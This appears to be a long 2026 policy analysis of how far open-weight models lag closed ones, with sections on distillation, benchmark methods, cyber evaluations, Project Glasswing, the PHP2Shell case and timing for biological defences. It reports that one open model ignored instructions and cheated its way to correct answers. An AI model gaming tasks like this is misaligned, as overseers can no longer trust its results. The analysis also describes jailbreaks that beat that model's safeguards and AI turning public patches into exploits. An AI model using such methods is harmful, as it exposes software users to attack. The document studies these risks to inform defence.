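American companies have asked their government to act in the meantime. OpenAI has called on Congress to pass legislation and strengthen export controls, according to 新智元. One bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify and punish adversarial distillation, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in April.

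One objection is that these companies sell products that the Chinese models undercut on price. Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the past quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, thought that cheaper models were fast enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. Both spoke to Axios for *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). K3.1 Pro's rates are half those of Claude Opus 5.5. 佘 describes the charge of distillation as a dart that Anthropic and its peers throw from the moral high ground.

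The agencies' advisory partly supports this suspicion, since it presents distillation as a threat to American technological leadership. But a company's claim can be true even if the company profits from it. OpenAI argues that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, which is a real safety problem no matter who makes the copy.

A proposed restriction is better judged by whether it changes the date on which a dangerous model becomes available to download. Preventing distillation or chip smuggling might delay that date, but banning American businesses from using Kimi would not, because the model would still be online and criminals would ignore the ban. The ban would mainly win customers for the closed companies and keep a cheap tool from American defenders like the staff at Hugging Face.

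Even the useful restrictions make it harder to bring open-weight developers into an agreement. American officials accuse Moonshot of theft and of using banned chips, but it is also one of the few open-weight developers to have deliberately weakened a model before publishing it. If the US government treats Moonshot only as a thief, the company has less reason to do that again.

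## How long the lead is and whether it is shrinking

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind closed ones. Evaluators tested different skills and counted from different dates, which explains much of the spread. For hacking, the skill that prompted both the American framework and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, the best estimate is probably four to seven months. For general ability, the lead looks shorter on well-known tests and longer on unfamiliar ones.

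### How to count the days

The usual way to measure the lead is to find the earliest closed model that did at least as well on some test as a given open-weight model, then count the time between the two releases. Raschka applied this method to an Artificial Analysis index that keeps one scale over the years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days later.

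Raschka's other figure for the same model, 93 days, is the lag as of 3 December, and it goes up by one every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Counting to 23 October, when Moonshot first offered access through its own service, gives 52 days. The right figure for judging a hold is 64 days, because it is the lag up to the day anyone could download the model.

All these figures measure gaps that have already closed. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 368, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will match it. A company planning a hold has to assume that the next gap will last about as long as earlier ones did. The record may understate how long gaps last, because a gap that takes unusually long to close isn't counted until it closes.

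The method can also understate open models' lag when closed models improve in jumps. Suppose a closed model scores 100 in January, another scores 120 in May, and an open-weight model scores 102 in July. The earliest closed model to score at least 102 is the one from May, so the method gives a lag of two months. But the open model is only slightly better than January's model and far below May's, and counting from January would give a lag of six months.

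One way around this is to fix score levels in advance, say every five points, and measure the time from when a closed model first passes each level to when an open-weight model does. In the example, the lag at 100 points is six months. The lags at 105 to 120 are still growing because no open-weight model has passed those levels yet.

### Public tests and private tests

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months on its general capabilities index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. Any one model's score on this index is quite uncertain, though.

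Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in the May data. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months before K2.6. But K2.6's confidence interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3. If its score was at the bottom of that range, the first closed model to match it was GPT-5, which is more than eight months older, and if it was at the top, no closed model had matched it yet. A one-month difference between two averages is small compared with that uncertainty.

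The gaps in points, 7 in October and 8 in May, are even harder to compare because the scores changed in between. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about 6 points apart in the October data and less than 3 apart in the May data. The rise from 7 to 8 is therefore very weak evidence about whether the capability gap grew.

A bigger problem is that developers can train for well-known tests. Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. If so, its index understates their lag. A 2026 forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, which used the method of fixed score levels and about 110 data points, supports the suspicion. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see.

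The private figure may be too high, though. People who run private tests often send open models to outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a private set of hard mathematics problems, which could have helped closed models pass each level earlier. These errors probably don't explain the whole difference of about four months, but they make ten months look like an upper limit.

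In the clearest single case, Z.ai described the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would have put it at most two months behind. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, tried the model on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. It also did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

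On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, the same model looked much closer, with 75.3% against 87.1% for Opus 4.8. This is partly because the public test is easier. On one of the school mathematics contests CAISI used, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, and a test can't show which model is ahead when both are close to full marks.

CAISI combined its results with a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

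**pᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))**

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. A 400-point lead in ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 50% chance to about 91%. GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But the method gives each model a single ability score, so it can't show that a model is strong on familiar kinds of task and weak on new ones.

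Epoch AI found a similar gap on its own test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, with open-weight models about seven months behind in September 2026. Few developers are likely to have trained a model for this task. An attacker's target is also usually something the model hasn't seen before, so the longer lags measured on private tests are probably more relevant for estimating misuse than the three or four months on the general index.

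### Hacking, on short and long tasks

AISI based its July 2026 estimate on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate exercises at four levels of difficulty, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. Somebody with a technical background but little security experience could do 18 of them, and eight usually needed an expert with more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each exercise. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

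The second kind of test asked models to carry out an entire attack on a simulated company network. The network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

So the lag was longer on the long task. AISI doesn't know whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI also gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than exercises. But the long task is the better guide for planning a hold, because a model that can finish an attack alone is far more useful to a novice than one that is good at parts of it.

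CAISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 also put its hacking skills level with Opus 4.6. The agreement is reassuring, but both agencies compared GLM-5.2 with models from before the large jump in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which came out in July, reached step 17 of a simulated cyberattack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The agencies did not estimate the lag in months. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark.

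Tests of general ability gave very different results for K3. Raschka puts it 95 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested K3 on a mix of programming, web search and customer service tasks. K3 may even have beaten Claude Fable 5, a model less than two months older, on those tasks, though Cloutier, Kan and colleagues still preferred Fable for their daily work.

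Open models repeated the April jump in hacking ability later in the year. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3 came out in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, based on an Epoch AI index of hacking tests. The two estimates may differ partly because they measure the lag from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the result as a comparison with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that the 6-7 months are counted back from October. If so, the lag when GLM-5.3 came out in August was about two months shorter,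 and the two estimates nearly agree.

In the most recent result, from 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, while open-weight models had become better at hacking.

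These estimates may somewhat overstate the lead, because evaluators spend less effort on open models than a determined attacker would. AISI did not tune its set-up for each open model and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, scores fell by 5 to 10%.

AISI gave every model the same amount of text to work with, but a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so an attacker with a fixed budget could run GLM-5.2 nearly twice as often.

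### The months before release

A comparison of release dates leaves out the time when a closed model was finished but not yet released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5, the version of Mythos for the general public.

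With that assumption, the lead of Mythos over GLM-5.3 depends heavily on where the count starts. It was about six months counted from the end of Mythos's training, four from its announcement in April and two from its public release in June. The last two figures differ because Anthropic restricted the model.

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and would normally release it in March, and an open-weight model matches it in July. If the developer delays the release until June, the measured lag falls from four months to one.

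As with repeated holds, the count should start from the planned release, here March. Counting from January would attribute two months of ordinary testing and preparation to the agreement. But companies rarely announce a launch date that they then abandon, so outsiders can only estimate the planned date. Signatories could solve this by telling a reviewer the planned date before they agree to a hold.

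Unreleased models also make it hard to tell how advanced the closed frontier is. OpenAI's published training data include an internal model that is ahead of anything the company sells, and Raschka uses scores that he accepts laboratories may have reached earlier in private. Open-weight developers finish their models before publishing them too, though Moonshot and Z.ai seem to wait much less time. A fair comparison of when each side knew how to build a given model would need finishing dates from both.

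### Whether the lead is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the lead is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each, because old tests become too easy. Within each era, they scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best result is 100, then average them. They find that the time open-weight models take to match an era's first important closed model halves with each new era.

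In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up, from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 in May 2025. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Measured against GPT-5.2, the better of the two closed models on the tests used, the lead shrank by about 30%, not half.

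The 8.5-month figure is also open to dispute. On Raschka's index, the original R1 had already matched o1-preview in January 2025, after 130 days, or 4.3 months. If that is the catch-up time for the start of the reasoning era, the agent era was slower and the trend disappears. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend, particularly when the analysts chose the eras and the tests afterwards.

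The other series point in different directions.

| Series | Earlier lag | Later lag | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) | Slightly longer |
| Forum analysis, 17 benchmarks | Shortest around January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private (2026) | Longer |
| Raschka, when weights came out | 71 days (Llama 3.1, July 2024), 130 days (R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | No clear trend |
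| Cloutier and colleagues, by era | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8–6 months (agents) | Shorter |
| AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026), about 5 (December 2026) | Shorter, then steady |

AISI's figures are the best evidence of a shorter lead, because the same team measured the same skill throughout. But the two ranges overlap, and AISI has not published the 2025 results in detail. It is reasonable to think the lead in hacking fell by a couple of months between 2025 and the middle of 2026 and has stayed about the same since.

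There is no good evidence that the lead in general ability is growing or shrinking in a lasting way. A single strong release can shorten the lag by a month or two, as K3.1 Pro did, but the lag then grows again until the next one. The four months in the running example of a hold are at the low end for hacking and fairly typical for general ability on public tests.

### Whether each month now contains more

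When closed models improve faster, each month of lead covers a larger difference in ability, so even a lead that stays the same length in months may have become more valuable. The most striking evidence of faster progress comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average, over small pieces of text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

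Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at the evaluation group METR, calculated the sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the figures for models since GPT-3.5. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Over a four-month lead, loss falls by 0.007 at the old rate and 0.052 at the new one.

The loss data don't show that a month of lead is now worth seven times as much, because loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, which can be enormous. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Yet the models' capabilities improved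 rapidly over that period of almost three years.

The acceleration may also be a one-off. gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then put two years of research into a single model around March 2026. If so, the company was catching up with where it should have been, and the pace will return to normal. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI measured loss on only a small amount of text. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

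Broader measures of ability show a smaller change, if any. METR researchers acknowledged on 5 December that OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend while two capability indices, one of them Epoch AI's, do not, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). They tentatively explain the discrepancy by differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs.

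Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. This single result is not yet enough to establish a new trend.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), also cautions that an industry can seem to keep speeding up when two companies have each sped up once. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and whichever company was faster became the frontier.

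More direct evidence from hacking suggests that the lead has kept its value, even though it has shrunk in months. Putting the midpoints of AISI's ranges into the formula that converts months into task length gives a rough comparison. In 2025, the lag and the doubling time were both about eight months, so closed models could complete hacking tasks about twice as long as open-weight models could. By July 2026, the lag was about 5.5 months and the doubling time 4.7, so the ratio was 2^(5.5/4.7), or about 2.25.

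So the lead in hacking became shorter in time, but the gap in ability did not shrink and may have grown, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend. Holding a model back for a given time would prevent somewhat more harm than it would have in 2025, as long as the hold ended before an open model caught up.

The figures on pretraining could matter more for the future length of the lead. Open-weight developers have not published comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their pretraining has sped up too. If it hasn't, and OpenAI's faster pace continues, the lead in months should start to grow during 2027.

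## What can be done before open models catch up

Estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and defenders have already tried to use a lead of about that length. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain important software. They found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them, and by the end of August people could download an open-weight model with similar skills. That was enough time for companies that control their own software and can update it quickly, but much of the rest of the internet needed longer, and most biological defences need even more time.

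### Who got Mythos Preview

Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. About 50 organisations got access at first. Many other companies build on these organisations' software, so one repair could protect a very large number of people.

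On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more partners, in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this group as covering industries that the first group mostly missed, including power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, so the original partners had almost five months with Mythos Preview before then and the newcomers had less than three. In that shorter time, a water company had to learn to use the model, check what it found and arrange repairs.

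Anthropic had expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. GLM-5.3 is only one model, so it doesn't strictly refute that forecast. But a defender who had planned on having just six months would have been less than halfway through them when the weights came out.

Also, only about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need them.

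### Ten thousand flaws and 75 patches

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

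Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers, and published the progress of the repairs.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by a security firm or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and that serious | 1,094 |
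| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Maintainers had patched about 14% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic says the number of patches is low because most of the reports were recent, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, which is well within a four-month lead, but this average leaves out the slow fixes if it covers only finished patches.

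The software industry's usual practice for disclosing flaws also takes up much of the lead. By convention, someone who finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Ninety days is three-quarters of a four-month lead. For a flaw reported on 22 May, the 90 days ended on 20 August, about a week before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights.

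Mozilla moved much faster with its Firefox browser. It fixed 271 flaws in a single release while testing Mythos Preview. In April it fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla can change Firefox's code itself and send the update straight to users, while a volunteer project may have to wait for many other companies to adopt its fix.

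Only part of Mozilla's improvement came from having a better model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits better techniques for steering models, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws were probably less serious on average than the 75 in the table. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. For a company in that position, a good public model may achieve much of what early access to a better one would.

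### How close GLM-5.3 came

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding security flaws but not at exploiting them, according to Z.ai's own scores. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments.

Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This fits the scores that Z.ai published.

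GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result from an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes some of its success as cheating. That is a reason to want outside tests as well as a developer's own scores.

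The model's safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and the same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison.

By the end of August, open-weight models had caught up with closed models at finding flaws and building many kinds of exploit, but defenders had more time to prepare for long attacks carried out from start to finish.

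### Fixes that attackers can use

Publishing a fix reveals where the flaw was, and people who haven't installed the fix are still vulnerable. Security researchers call the delay between publishing a fix and installing it the patch gap. It used to matter less because working backwards from a fix to an attack took rare expertise.

Anthropic tested how much AI changes this. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight. It also built eight exploits from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public. The slowest of the Windows exploits took less than six hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies often take much longer to install a fix, because they have to check that it won't crash anything and many fixes require taking a system offline.

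By October, an open-weight model could also turn published security fixes into working attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), working with colleagues at Epoch AI, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. They used only information available when each version came out. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox releases they tried, which dated from 17 September to 26 October. Each attack could have stolen files from a user who merely visited a malicious page.

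Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, mostly for preparation and early experiments, so a beginner could not have repeated it with just $1,000. Similar spending on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make further attacks harder.

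Ament and colleagues encountered no refusals or safeguards from any company hosting the model. They had described the work as a security exercise, but their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attack.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix is public for seven days before users receive it, and an attacker needs two days to turn it into an exploit, the attacker has five days to use that exploit. An attacker who needed two weeks would have no time, because users would already have the fix. To close the gap, Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the main release sooner.

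The more flaws defenders find through a programme like Glasswing, the more fixes they publish, and attackers can use each fix as a clue until users install it. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* describes a jump in reported flaws after April, which Epoch AI attributes to AI. A fix that users installed by July was no help to an attacker who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September, but a fix they had not yet installed might have helped. The lead is therefore most useful for repairs that people can publish and install before it ends.

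### The PHP emergency

In October, website owners had to rush to install an important fix for PHP, a free programming language that about 70% of websites run on. Researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over machines that run PHP.

In *PHP2Shell*, Pearlman (2026) reports that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. A small group kept the problem secret for about ten weeks while it prepared the fix, then gave it to the biggest hosting companies before the public release on 21 October, much as Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

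News of the flaws leaked the day before the release, when their reference numbers appeared on forums and Calif accidentally published a video of its own exploit working. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) thinks some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

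Many operators were not ready for the PHP patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to check that it had installed. According to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026), the patches covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers run outdated versions.

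Arghire also reports that mass activity by attackers began shortly after the release. This doesn't seem to have led to mass break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found some exploitation but no mass attacks, and by 30 October Whittaker had seen no initial wave of them either. Much of the internet was still vulnerable then, and he expected patching to continue for some time.

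In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because the lack of mass attacks has at least two good explanations: the largest hosts had the fix early, and the flaws were difficult to exploit. Whittaker credits both and adds that we might not be as lucky next time.

Ten weeks was enough to write a difficult fix and get it to the companies with the most servers, so that work would fit within even a three-month lead, but getting the fix onto the remaining servers would take longer. The PHP case also shows that defenders can do this kind of work with a model that is available to others, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 broadly in July.

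Staffing is harder to fix in a few months. The PHP Foundation (2026), the nonprofit that supports the PHP language, announced a grant in May for a new security team. The money came from a fund that the Linux Foundation had announced in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the team can't be credited to Anthropic's restraint. By October the PHP Foundation was receiving more bug reports with about the same number of contributors.

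### Biology takes longer

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with only a basic scientific background to make or obtain biological weapons and use them. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, describes the safeguards in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025) as tighter security against theft of the model, training it to refuse questions about bioweapons, and new defences against jailbreaks. He took Anthropic's concern as a warning that a freely downloadable equivalent might follow within months.

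Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and relied on safeguards that it could maintain only while the model stayed on its own servers. These safeguards could reduce misuse of the model, but they did nothing to make a population harder to infect.

The length of the lead is also much less clear than for hacking. The lead has no definite starting date, because Anthropic said only that it couldn't rule the danger out, and its end is uncertain too. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out seven months after Claude Opus 4. If skill in biology kept pace with general ability, an open-weight model would have matched Claude Opus 4 by June 2026, and probably some months earlier.

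But that inference is weak. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other capabilities, and the same caution applies to a general score, because a developer can remove dangerous biology from the training data and still produce a model that programs well. Only direct tests of open-weight models on the relevant biological tasks can establish the date.

Missing safeguards are easier to observe. When Anthropic tested DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, it found few if any guardrails on sensitive biological questions, but the model was not yet highly capable in that area. Adler worried that a successor might have the ability and still lack the guardrails. He also accepts that Anthropic may have overestimated the danger, since getting laboratory materials could be harder than getting the knowledge. The laboratory trial mentioned earlier supports this doubt for mid-2025 models, because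 AI had no significant effect on whether novices could complete the work.

Several important defences take longer than seven months to put in place. One is requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. President Biden ordered a screening framework in October 2023, officials published it in April 2024, and the rule for federally funded buyers was due to start in April 2025, about 18 months after the order. In May 2025, the month Claude Opus 4 came out, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. A DNA company can tighten its own checks much sooner, but a buyer with bad intentions can look for one that hasn't tightened its checks.

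Vaccines take a long time even in an emergency. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccine eleven months later. That vaccine built on years of earlier research, and most people got their first dose later still. Nobody can start on a vaccine against a specific new virus until the virus is identified, so the useful work while closed models are ahead is on general vaccine technology and factories.

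Disease surveillance also takes a long time to build. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched a national system for detecting the Covid virus in sewage in September 2020 and added its data to the public Covid tracker in February 2022. Extending an existing system to another germ should be faster than building a new one.

### What fits into three to seven months

The cases suggest a rough division between defences that people can finish during the lead and those they can only start.

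| Defence | Time it takes | During a lead of 3–7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing and updating a browser | Weeks | Can finish |
| Writing a hard fix for PHP and giving it to large hosts | About 10 weeks | Can finish |
| Patching flaws in volunteer-run software | About 2 weeks each, plus the wait | Can finish the most urgent |
| Updating every server that uses the software | Months or years | Can start |
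| A national rule on DNA screening | About 18 months, as planned | Can start |
| A vaccine against a new virus | 11 months for Covid | Can prepare |

The length of the lead matters most in the third row. A project that has 20 serious flaws and can fix one every two weeks will fix about six in three months and 15 in seven. If it fixes the worst six first, the extra four months matter less than they would if all 20 were equally serious. Hiring a second person who can do the same work would help about as much as doubling the lead.

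Giving defenders early access to a model protects against hacking better than withholding it from everyone. Under a full hold, Mozilla would have heard in April that Mythos was dangerous but would have had to look for flaws with an older model. It could still have improved its methods, but would probably have found far fewer of the flaws that an attacker could find with GLM-5.3 in September.

The running example shows roughly how much leakage is tolerable under early access. A full four-month hold avoids 32 units of harm, and lasting defences that cut later harm by 10% avoid 24. If early access produces those defences and a full hold doesn't, the restriction has to prevent only 20% of the extra harm during the lead for early access to match the full hold. If the defences cut later harm by only 2%, the restriction has to prevent 68%.

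Adding partners increases the risk of a leak. If each organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of letting an outsider misuse its access, the chance of at least one such leak over four months is about 18% with 50 organisations and 55% with 200. Since the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off an account once it notices the misuse. A leak would be much worse if partners held copies of the weights.

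The choice between early access for selected partners and a general release with safeguards is less clear. Anthropic argued in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone, then put Fable 5 on general sale in June. Until then, early access was probably the best option. After that, the case for a short list of partners is weaker, because a public model with good safeguards reaches the hospitals and small software projects that the list leaves out.

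Early access to the model matters much less in biology, because the people who screen DNA orders, stockpile masks or build vaccine factories mostly need money and a specific warning. A developer can give health agencies its test results without delaying a release.

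## Whether using the best open model as the baseline weakens safeguards

Once anyone can download an open-weight model that is as dangerous as a closed one, the closed developer has little reason to keep withholding its model. It may also decide it no longer needs the refusals, classifiers and account bans that guard the model once it is on sale. Several leading companies' policies allow this. The open model's availability is a fairly good reason to release the closed model but a much weaker reason to drop its safeguards, because a popular closed product can do harm that an open model with far fewer users would not.

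### What the companies' policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, which set out the abilities developers consider dangerous and what they will do about them. At least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to other developers' models. At least four of the six have since revised their frameworks.

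OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in an area such as hacking or biology if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with dangerous abilities in that area and no comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

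The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer is very easy to meet when that developer publishes weights, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. The clause also applies to any rival model above OpenAI's "High" threshold, and two models above that threshold can differ greatly in capability. One way for a model to count as High for hacking is to automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. An open-weight model might barely meet that criterion while OpenAI's best model far exceeded it. The main protection would then be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

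OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, has no clause about relaxing safeguards because of a competitor. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, though OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable.

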